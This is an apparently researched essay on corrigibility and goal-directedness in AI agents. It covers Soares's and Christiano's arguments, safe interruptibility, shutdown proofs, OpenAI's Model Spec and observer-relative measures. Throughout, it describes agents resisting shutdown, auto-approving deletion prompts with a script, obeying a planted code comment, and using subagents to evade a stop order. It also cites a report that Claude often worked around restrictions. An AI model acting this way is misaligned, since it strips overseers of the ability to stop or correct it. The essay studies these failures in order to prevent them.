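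The argument works only if the target stays the same whatever the operator says. If an agent's target is a passing test suite and nothing else, a message to stop makes success less likely, and an agent with enough skill will find a way around it. But if the target is whatever the operator now asks for, the message changes which outcome counts as success, so the agent has nothing to get around.

Skill at removing obstacles might then even help the operator. If a message arrived garbled, a persistent agent would ask the operator to repeat it. If the connection to the operator broke, the agent might try to restore it before doing anything drastic.

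Soares expects the target to be wrong because an AI will probably pursue a tangle of things that were merely correlated with the intended goal in training, as in the birth control example. This argument makes the premise more plausible but doesn't establish it. If developers train a model to follow instructions, the instructions themselves are among the things correlated with success, so even a distorted target may depend on them.

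It may depend on them in an unhelpful way, though. A model might learn to keep its operator content, which usually means doing what the operator asks but sometimes means hiding a failed test. Soares's argument also doesn't require a target that ignores the operator in every respect. An agent could accept any instruction about what to build and still resist one to stop building. (How training algorithms respond to interruptions is partly a mathematical question, with some formal results.)

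### Planning without wanting

In the comments on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to its use of "wanting". If someone asks a good language model how to get X despite certain obstacles, it will suggest something that accounts for them. If someone then connects the model to tools that carry out its suggestions, the combination will keep turning back towards X. The combination wants X by Soares's definition, but Christiano thought arguments about AI risk need a different kind of wanting.

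Christiano asked what happens if someone queries the same model for the action that would bring about the most Y. It might keep pursuing X. If it instead answers the new question just as well, that would suggest it is merely good at predicting the consequences of actions.

Another commenter said they could devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Someone replied that this only shows that a person can plan for an outcome without wanting it. A person who answers when asked for such a plan probably still wants something that answering helps them achieve.

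One of Soares's defenders similarly replied to Christiano that a model wanting whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want things. Soares's post is about whether ability at long tasks goes together with wanting, which is a separate question from how far people can see and control what a system wants.

This seems to be the right reading of Soares's definition. An agent that keeps turning back towards a target passes the perturbation test for that target, whether the target came from the prompt or from an accident of training. But Christiano's objection still counts against the argument about shutdown, because if a system's target comes from the prompt, changing the prompt will usually change the target.

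The commenters also argued about whether a model that only answers questions could complete long tasks. One quoted an argument Soares had made elsewhere, that a complete plan for a long project would need a branch for every possible surprise and so would be far too big to write down. Even in chess, no program can list all its moves before the game begins, because they depend on the opponent's moves. A useful plan for a long project therefore has to include something that keeps reasoning as surprises come in.

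The obvious response is to ask the model again after every surprise. Each time, it gives the action that now looks best for X, and perhaps it never has a goal beyond giving a good answer. The commenter who suggested this imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews the AI's work an hour at a time and rates how useful it looks for the final result. Training on those ratings might produce an AI whose goal is to do work its reviewer will approve of, with no goals about the state of the project in six months. The commenter admitted that this could work much less well than training on the final result, but thought it was unclear whether it would.

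The same commenter compared this arrangement to a company, which can pursue a plan for many years through employees who don't care about it. In another comparison, the model is a short-sighted employee whom a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting. Somebody objected that the employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The answer was that this is true, but that how far ahead people's wants extend matters a lot for judging danger.

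Someone else restated the disagreement as one about where to draw the system's boundary. The language model alone might have no worrying goal, but the model combined with the software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step might behave very much as though it had one.

This matters for the operator because a message to stop has to reach the part of the system that holds the target. Suppose the coding agent's harness prompts the model every few minutes with "What should happen next to get the tests to pass?" The operator tells the model to stop, and it does. Then the harness sends the prompt again, the model answers, and work resumes. The model may not be stubborn, since it would have answered a different question just as readily, but the operator has still failed to stop the agent. Whoever maintains the harness needs to know this.

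Defenders of the view that language model agents can do long tasks without dangerous wants also relied on how agents worked in 2023. Engineers directed the agents by writing their prompts and harnesses, and anyone could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. One commenter who made this argument conceded that it would fail if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to train agents, which makes it harder to assume that an agent's direction comes only from its prompt.

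### An agent with more than one goal

A later review of Soares's post accepts that an AI may want to finish a long task, and adds that it may also want to be helpful and act with integrity. People often combine such desires, as when an accountant works late to close the books by Friday but still refuses to invent a missing number. If the desire to act with integrity is strong enough, it will override the desire to finish the task whenever the two conflict.

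A preference for obedience that is strong enough now may not be strong enough once the agent gets better at its job. Suppose the agent values passing the tests at 10 points and obeying a message to stop at 6. If carrying on raises the chance of passing the tests by *p*, it is worth 10*p* points, so the agent carries on whenever *p* is above 0.6. At *p* = 0.5 it stops. If a later version of the agent is more skilful and *p* rises to 0.9, carrying on is worth 9 points and the agent ignores the message, even though it values obedience as much as before.

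An observer who tested only the early version would have seen an agent that always stopped, and couldn't have told it apart from an agent with a strict rule to stop when told, however many points are at stake. Varying how close the agent is to finishing when the message arrives would help, since an agent that weighs points should be most likely to carry on when only one test is left.

The review mentions two other ways in which an AI that is good at long tasks might still be safe. Its wanting to finish the task might never make turning against its operators attractive, even in situations that didn't come up in training. Or people might keep humans involved in each step instead of building AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer thinks both are possible in principle, but that all three ideas face plenty of difficulties.

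### Retargetability

Christiano's question about X and Y resembles Flint's question about whether an optimizing system is retargetable, meaning that a very small change can give it a different target, which it then pursues just as effectively as the old one. Altering a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the vase to another spot, but no change that small would make a ball roll to a different place in the valley.

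A system can be both retargetable and robust. The robot still reaches its new spot if somebody moves the vase along the way. For an AI agent, the small change may be one sentence from the operator. Most operators would like an agent that gives up its old target on request and then pursues the new one despite many kinds of obstacles.

To measure this, an observer has to perturb the agent again after the new instruction. For example, an operator might interrupt two coding agents and ask them to write a user manual instead. Both start at once, but then a package fails to install. The first agent works around the problem and finishes the manual. The second reads the error message, notices five failing tests, and goes back to repairing them. An observer who watched for only a minute after the new instruction would have rated both agents as perfectly retargetable.

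The same goes for stopping. An agent that stops when asked may start again when the harness sends a routine reminder that the task isn't finished, or when it sees a new report of failing tests. The observer can send these messages on purpose and check whether the agent stays idle. If it does, the operator's one-sentence request to stop has given it a new target that it holds to as firmly as the old one.

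An agent that changed its target in response to any sentence would be dangerous. A code base might contain a stranger's comment telling any AI that reads it to delete the tests. As text, that comment is just as small a change as a message from the operator. The agent should change course for the operator but not for the stranger, so the observer needs to measure its response to each separately and needs a way to tell the two people apart.

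### Who counts as the operator?

Identifying the operator is difficult. One essay on corrigibility (roughly, an AI's openness to correction by people) considers an AI that a person can correct by pressing a button. The designers define a correction as a press of the button, or an electric charge in the wire behind it. They assume a person will press the button, but their definition doesn't mention the person.

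The AI might therefore replace the person with a robot that presses the button in the same circumstances. This would change nothing under the AI's own definition of a correction. The AI might still keep the person because the replacement could take a lot of resources, because the operator might know something useful that the robot doesn't, or because it might have a rough aversion to harming people. But an AI that cares about keeping the button in working order might notice that people get ill and die, and conclude that a robot would be more reliable.

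The coding agent could do this on a smaller scale. Suppose its harness requires a person to type "yes" before any command that deletes files. If the agent's target includes "get a yes before deleting anything", the agent could meet it with a short script that types "yes". The approval step would still run, but it would no longer serve its only purpose, which is to let a person decide whether files are deleted.

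The essay suggests either defining the operator properly, which it describes as very hard, or protecting the operator physically and mentally. In the discussion that followed, someone proposed avoiding the definition. A sail makes a boat move with the wind without measuring the wind, because the wind can easily push it. Similarly, the AI could defer to whatever controls its input channel without anyone having to define what that is.

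Others objected that whatever controls the operator then becomes the operator too. One participant pointed out that the operator's spouse influences the input channel, as do the director of the film the operator watched yesterday, the dolphin in that film, and ultimately the whole world.

The reply was that this is less bad than it sounds, because anyone with that much control over the operator could replace the AI anyway. Operators therefore have to protect themselves just as they protect the AI. And an AI that does what its current operator wants won't take over the channel, because the operator doesn't want it to. A critic answered that as soon as the AI can take over the channel, it controls itself and so, by this definition, has become its own operator without any change to its goal.

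An observer who uses the target "what the operator now asks" faces the same choice. An agent that obeys an intruder with a stolen password gets a perfect score if the observer defines the operator as whoever controls the input channel, but fails if the observer defines the operator as a particular person.

Even if the observer names the person whose requests define the agent's goal, the agent can influence what that person asks for. Suppose the agent has repaired 7 tests and persuades the operator that the other 5 don't matter. The operator says "fine, leave it there", and the agent has done what the operator now asks. This may have been good advice if those 5 tests really were pointless. To tell advice from manipulation, the observer would have to know what the operator would have asked for after hearing an accurate account, and can't learn that from the list of passing tests.

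### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

When a model is deployed, somebody has to decide whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that this chain of command is basically unchanged and that instructions at the highest level can come only from the Model Spec.

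By this account the coding agent has several operators, and they may disagree. Suppose the company that sells the agent has forbidden it to edit tests, and a user asks it to delete the five that still fail. A refusal fails if the target is "what the user now asks" but succeeds if the target is "what the chain of command calls for". The stranger's comment in the code base is not part of that chain. The Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, so a message doesn't gain authority just by reaching the model.

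The Model Spec mostly treats operators as the source of the target, but what they ask for is more than their literal words. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The passages Mowshowitz quotes warn against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. A model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't act on its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as if the user had already chosen it.

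For example, the operator might say "stop" when the coding agent has edited two of three connected files, so that the program no longer starts. The quoted passages suggest that the agent should stop and explain that the program won't start until somebody finishes or undoes the edits. An agent that took the word literally would stop and say nothing, while one that trusted its own judgment would finish the third file because it was sure the operator would be glad.

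OpenAI's revised Model Spec also has a new section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that the model should actively support attempts to stop or correct it and say so if it disagrees.

Under another new note, the model must not get around a restriction by delegating or by acting indirectly, which affects where an observer should draw the system's boundary. Suppose the coding agent has started a second agent to work on half of the failing tests. The operator tells the first agent to stop, and it does, but the second carries on until all 200 tests pass. The system obeyed if it is only the first agent, but not if it includes whatever that agent has set in motion. An observer who wants to know whether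 a model follows the Model Spec needs the wider boundary.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the spec. Other developers have the same difficulty. In most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

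A restriction on an AI agent is often an instruction from someone who isn't there to repeat it. If the agent successfully works around a restriction, an observer who counts restrictions as part of the environment will record a recovery and find the agent admirably persistent, while one who counts them as instructions will record a failure to do what people asked.

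## How do learning algorithms treat an operator's interruptions?

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, but half the time its operator interrupts it and it gets nothing. Before it starts, it can give up 0.1 of reward to make interruption impossible.

Suppose an operator interrupts an agent half the time. The agent's reward is 1 if it isn't interrupted and 0 if it is, and preventing interruption reduces the reward by 0.1. If the designer treats interruption as part of the environment, leaving the operator alone is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and prevention is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so an agent that maximizes reward will prevent interruption. But if the agent values its actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it, leaving the operator alone is worth 1 and prevention is still worth 0.9, so it will leave the operator alone.

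More generally, the first agent prevents interruption whenever the reward it gives up to do so is smaller than the probability of interruption. The second never gives up reward to prevent interruption, however likely interruption is, and is indifferent when prevention would not reduce its reward.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) studies agents of the first kind, which have beliefs and preferences about whether their shutdown button is pressed. It proves, under conditions that seem fairly innocent, that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and that a patient enough agent will give up some reward now to prevent a press later. Suppose the reward for finishing comes *n* steps after the sacrifice, and each step of delay makes it worth 10% less to the agent. The sacrifice is worthwhile if 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ is more than 0.1, which holds for up to 15 steps.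 With a 1% loss per step, the limit is 160 steps. The patience an agent needs for long tasks therefore also gives it more reason to interfere with the button.

Researchers who want the second kind of agent have to keep the operator out of its calculations. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), work on safe interruptibility does this through the learning rule, and work on corrigibility through the utility function.

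### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry. Ignoring travel time, going outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

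To prevent this, they model an interruption as a policy that temporarily replaces the agent's own. After a history *h* of actions and observations, the agent takes action *a* with probability

*θ* *I*(*h*) π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − *θ* *I*(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*).

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as "stop moving". *I*(*h*) is the probability that the designers' rule calls for an interruption after history *h*, for instance because the operator has sent a signal. *θ* is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong stress that *θ* and *I* are part of the agent, not the environment. Both describe how the agent responds to the operator's signal rather than how often the operator sends it.

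An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning what would be best without them. More precisely, for any *I* and any interruption policy, there must be a schedule on which *θ* rises towards 1 while, in the long run, the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

*θ* can't be 1 from the start, because an agent that is always stopped at the same place may never learn what lies beyond it. On one schedule that works, an interruption fails with probability 1/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. The guarantee therefore allows a button that sometimes does nothing, which would be hard to accept on a dangerous machine.

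### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning from reward. Both keep a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards the reward it earned plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action in the table, and Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes.

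In the opening example, the agent first decides whether to prevent interruptions. It then either finishes, which earns 1, or stops, which earns 0. An interruption forces it to stop. Ignoring discounting, the algorithms learn these values:

| First action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prevent interruption | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Q-learning assigns a value of 1 to leaving the operator alone, however often the operator forces a stop, because it calculates that value from the best next action, which is finishing. Sarsa averages over the actions that occur, including forced stops, so it learns that interruptions reduce reward.

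Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified version updates its table using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forced a different one. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so they don't cover a robot that can break itself beyond repair. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for a much more powerful idealized agent, which can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

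The result for Q-learning also depends on what the training log records. In the table, the interrupted agent's action is logged as "stop". If it is logged instead as "finish" with no reward, Q-learning learns that finishing is worth 0.5 on average and prefers prevention, which is worth 0.9. Logging the interruption this way makes it part of the environment, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though the algorithm and the operator are the same.

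Even with the right log, an agent that acts as though no interruption will come has no reason to prepare for one. An operator who shuts the coding agent down at 2 a.m. every night may well interrupt it halfway through editing three connected files. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, since the agent should prepare for them without resisting them.

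### Modified actions

The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads to each new state. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a function *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. The resulting modified-action Markov decision process covers anything that changes an agent's actions, including an operator's override, a faulty motor or damage. The function can depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a neural network before letting it act.

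Kenton and colleagues, whose causal definition of an agent came up earlier, redraw this model with the override as a chance event between the agent's decision and the next state. This makes clear that the agent doesn't know about the override when it decides.

The standard definitions of the best policy all agree in an ordinary Markov decision process, but Langlois and Everitt show that they give different policies once somebody modifies the agent's actions.

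| Algorithm | How it judges what to do | Response to modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best next action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | By a next action drawn from its own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the next action that takes place | Ignores them for the present action, adapts to later ones |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward that a whole policy earns | Adapts to all of them |

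Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. They are a form of policy search, a family of methods that seem to adapt to interruptions by default. Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure these methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Developers usually train language models with other forms of policy search, so the guarantee for Q-learning may not carry over to the coding agent.

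Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. After 100 million training steps, the agents behaved as follows.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
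|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right. If an agent ignores modifications, it leaves the switch alone but doesn't see what is wrong with being drunk. (Virtual Sarsa's result is the least steady, since individual runs went back and forth between strategies.)

A designer can get both cases right by choosing what the log records in each. For the off switch, it should record the action that took place, which makes the interruption a modification. For the whisky, it should record the action the agent chose, which makes the stumbling part of the environment. An agent trained with Q-learning would then leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky. If the designer swapped the two records, the agent would interfere with the switch and drink the whisky. This remedy works only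 if the modification depends solely on the state and the action the agent chose there, so it fails for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

In a third experiment, a supervisor checked the agent's behaviour in a simulation, and the reward function had a flaw. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw openly and earned little, because the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt think these agents are arguably preferable to ones that earned more, because they made the flaw obvious.

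### Handing back control

Robotics researchers still use this division between the agent's policy and the operator's. *Q-OIL* (2026), which describes a method for learning from human interventions, models the robot's behaviour as a mixture of a human policy and the robot's own policy, with a separate function that determines when the human takes over.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied what happens after a human operator returns control to a drone. They simulated drones that had to avoid other aircraft using incomplete information, and therefore relied on memory. During an override, a drone's memory keeps updating, but with the results of manoeuvres the drone didn't choose. They ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, with and without an override, and found more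 collisions in the overridden flights after the drone regained control.

They then gave the drone two extra inputs: the action it had last proposed, and whether a supervisor had replaced it. The best design had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard one, and flew just as well without interruptions. They conclude that "safe interruption does not guarantee safe handback".

This design is almost the reverse of one in which the agent acts as though interruptions don't exist. In training, Conrad and colleagues didn't give the drone credit or blame for the supervisor's moves, but its estimates of future reward included interruptions. The interruptions came at random times, so the drone couldn't have learned to avoid them, and the experiments don't show whether it would try to avoid them if it could.

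Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a theoretical agent that decides for itself when to interrupt its own control. It earns rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a very large loss as possible, so a long run of good rewards makes it more cautious about anything new. Whenever the total reward it expects falls below a threshold, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a human operator. It also hands over control at random to learn from the mentor, with a probability that falls to 1% per step by the millionth step.

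The agent provably does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time eventually, and events of a certain simple kind never happen for the first time while it is acting on its own. The agent is therefore guaranteed to avoid simple kinds of harm only if all its mentors would avoid them. The theorems don't cover an operator who wants to step in when the agent is confident, because in this model the agent decides when to hand over control.

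*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" in a different sense, to describe an agent that adapts when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request during a web task. Here the operator sets the target, so an agent that ignored the interruption would fail. The six language models tested often continued with outdated assumptions.

### Shutdown instructability

All these models assume that the operator interrupts at the right moments. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes the operator's judgment in the model. The agent makes a first decision, D₁, which can affect what the operator sees. The operator then makes a request, H, either to shut down or to carry on. The agent's second decision, D₂, is whether to comply. S records whether the agent and everything it has created have shut down, and U measures how good the result is for the operator, with 0 as neutral.

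They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the operator requests shutdown, the agent always shuts down. This must hold even in situations where the operator would not normally ask.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the operator requests shutdown whenever, on the information the operator has, carrying on would be worse than shutting down.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not leave the operator below the neutral level, on average.

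Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent has an expected U of at least 0. If carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant operator asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. So expected U is at least as high as it would be if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give at least 0.

The proof requires all three conditions. Suppose letting the coding agent continue is worth 1 to the operator in 70% of runs and −6 in the other 30%, when the agent would damage customer data. Shutting it down is worth 0.

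| What goes wrong | Expected value to the operator |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |
| The operator notices only half of the bad runs | 0.7 × 1 − 0.15 × 6 = −0.2 |
| The agent obeys only half of the requests | 0.7 × 1 − 0.15 × 6 = −0.2 |
| Shutdown costs the operator 3, because so much depends on the agent | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 |

The second row involves no disobedience. Carey and Everitt therefore call shutdown instructability "a joint property of the agent and human". An agent that has this property with an attentive engineer may lose it with a tired one, even though its code is the same. The guarantee also fails if S leaves something out, such as a second agent that the first one started, which keeps working.

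They also prove that an agent meets the obedience and vigilance conditions if and only if the operator is free to change their mind. This means the operator would do at least as well as if the agent were shut down, even after any change in what they want that doesn't make them less vigilant.

The definition allows some manipulation. An agent could influence the operator's mood, or even manipulate them into being vigilant, if this did enough good to make up for the manipulation. Thornley requires that an agent never try to get the button pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, because an agent may be right to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

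A bigger difficulty is that vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the operator. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if developers could write that down, they could build an AI to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions. They also examine older proposals that avoid this problem. One, utility indifference, compensates the agent for shutdown so that it gains nothing by avoiding a shutdown request. But the agent then plans as though no request will come, so it may create other agents that don't shut down. Utility indifference also doesn't ensure vigilance, which has to be assumed separately.

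### The corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) changes the agent's goal instead. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if the operator's signals could no longer change the goal, where shutdown counts as a change. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by avoiding those signals.

The transformation first gives the agent a free option to refuse a change. It then rewards each action at once with the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused. This reward is the same whether the agent really refuses or not. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting, and the agent considers only this immediate reward. With a bonus of 0.05, the opening example looks like this:

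| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator alone, refuse to stop | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the operator alone, accept | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Prevent interruption, refuse to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prevent interruption, accept | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Under the original goal, the agent can refuse to stop without loss, so it has no reason to accept a loss to prevent the operator from interrupting. The transformed goal also removes any reason to refuse, so the agent leaves the operator alone and stops when asked.

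Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include staying unchanged as an end in itself. Until a signal arrives, the agent also performs as well as it would have with the original goal, provided the world responds to its actions the same way whichever goal it has.

In practice, the agent has to learn the long-run values. The same estimate appears in both versions of an action, so an error in it can't make refusal look better than acceptance. But if the agent wrongly valued prevention at 1.02 instead of 0.9, it would still choose it.

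Hudson tested the method in a small grid where the agent had to cross two tiles that could shut it down, one "proper" and one "improper". The agent was meant to disable the improper tile and accept shutdown from the proper one. The proper tile sent its signal 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and 92% when only the proper one was, so they accepted nearly every signal. The other agents accepted shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs. One of these agents was unable to refuse shutdown, and with only the proper tile active, it disabled the tile in about 80% of runs, as expected from the calculation of 0.9 against 0.5. Hudson hasn't tested the method on language models.

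The designer has to decide which signals count as "proper" messages from the operator, and all other signals count as part of the environment. The theorem doesn't protect against mistakes in this choice. The agent may treat a real operator's message as an obstacle if it isn't classed as proper, and it will accept any intruder's message that is. Hudson extends the proof to agents that the first one creates, but only if the designer already knows which actions create agents that would resist correction. To identify those actions, someone has to decide where one agent ends and another begins.

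The transformed goal also gives the agent no reason to allow a signal if the agent would lose nothing by preventing it. Hudson therefore says that developers should make sure the agent loses something by disrupting the signals. It would help to follow *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system.

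## Does dependence on the observer make goal-directedness subjective?

The verdict on the coding agent depends on the target, the perturbations and the boundary, all of which an observer has to choose. Two recent papers draw general conclusions from this kind of dependence. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, a train's speed is relative to a reference frame, but observers who use the same frame can agree on the speed.

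### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues use a definition on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what it observes in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice. They support this partly with mathematics and partly with examples.

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Formal support | Examples |
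|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where to draw it | Jiang's result that the best policy can depend on it | A person with a stick |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | None beyond the causal models in the examples | Models in which adding a variable changes what counts as a decision |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A reward of zero fits any behaviour | A broken thermostat, a rock |
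| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A 2023 theorem about policies | A policy that never changes its rule |

A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its action, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Making this judgment precise requires a causal model, and someone has to choose which variables go into it.

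They point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. The formal result behind these examples comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal, so no behaviour can rule out that reward.

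This result shows only that "optimal for some reward" is much too weak a test. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) already gives the zero reward a score of zero. Abel and colleagues could fairly reply that MEG does this by comparing the system with random behaviour, and that this comparison is itself a choice.

A robot that turns left at a red light and right at a green one illustrates the argument about adaptation. The robot adapts if the observer counts any response to the lights as adaptation, but not if the observer counts only a change in the robot's rule. The theorem extends this to all policies.

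Even if each condition depends on a choice, it doesn't follow that agency does, because agency requires all four conditions at once. Suppose a system had a goal only if the observer drew a wide boundary, and was the source of its own actions only if the observer drew a narrow one. No frame would then meet both conditions, so all observers would agree that the system had no agency. The conclusion follows if observers can make the four choices independently. Independence is plausible for many systems, but Abel and colleagues don't prove it. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work.

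They also call the choices arbitrary, but that is a further claim, because two frames can give different verdicts even when one is much better. Attributing to a rock the goal of looking like a rock, for example, doesn't help anyone predict anything about it. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers might select frames by how well they predict or explain, and if that works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

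### Two mice

MEG's usual model contains one agent in an environment that has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Both mice smell the cheese and choose where to go at the same time. If they are cooperating, it doesn't matter which one finds it. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

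Game theorists solve such problems by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model. But a quantity can be hard to compute without being subjective. For example, a chess position has a best move even if no computer could find it by checking every continuation.

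The example also raises a problem that has nothing to do with computing time. Suppose a piece of cheese worth 3 lies to the left and one worth 2 to the right, and mice that choose the same piece split it equally. In one equilibrium, each mouse goes left 80% of the time. Its expected share is then

- going left: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8
- going right: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.

If the observer treats the other mouse as a fixed part of the environment, neither direction gets this mouse more cheese. Its MEG is therefore zero, although both mice are competing perfectly for cheese.

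The experimenter can correct this with a perturbation, replacing the rival with a mouse trained always to go left. Going right is then worth 2 and going left only 1.5. A mouse that wants cheese will start going right, while a mouse with a habit of going left four times in five will carry on doing so. The measure lacked a parameter, the other mouse's policy, and varying it shows which kind of mouse is being tested. This is much harder to do when the other agents are millions of people, but that is a practical obstacle.

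Rajcic and Søgaard also make a more philosophical argument, that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only how a system relates to the framework someone used to model it, and no underlying property of the system. But facts about relations can be objective. For example, whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion.

They ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. They also recommend realistic simulations with many agents, in which researchers could watch for features such as persistence without assuming any mental states. That seems sensible, but researchers would still have to decide what the agents were persisting at and which disturbances to include.

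### Looking for goals inside the system

Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of the idea that an observer could avoid these choices by looking inside a system for its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, with different clouds for each task. They then trained classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance.

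Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because many different sets of weights can do the same job, so a goal doesn't correspond to a unique pattern of weights. They grant that a different kind of classifier might have done better. Someone could probably find out which task a network had learned by giving it points from both tasks and checking its answers. The experiment therefore shows that the learned task is hard to read from raw weights, not that there is no fact about which task was learned. Sorting points is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal, since the networks had no end state to return to after a disturbance.

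Their other objection to looking inside the system is that part of a goal may lie outside it. A mouse might learn to find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. No probe of its brain would find "cheese", although the mouse reliably ends up with cheese.

The nearest thing to a published reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which cites them and combines behavioural with internal evidence. Its agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that received each grid as text. The experimenters trained probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working, to guess what was in each square. The main probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too.

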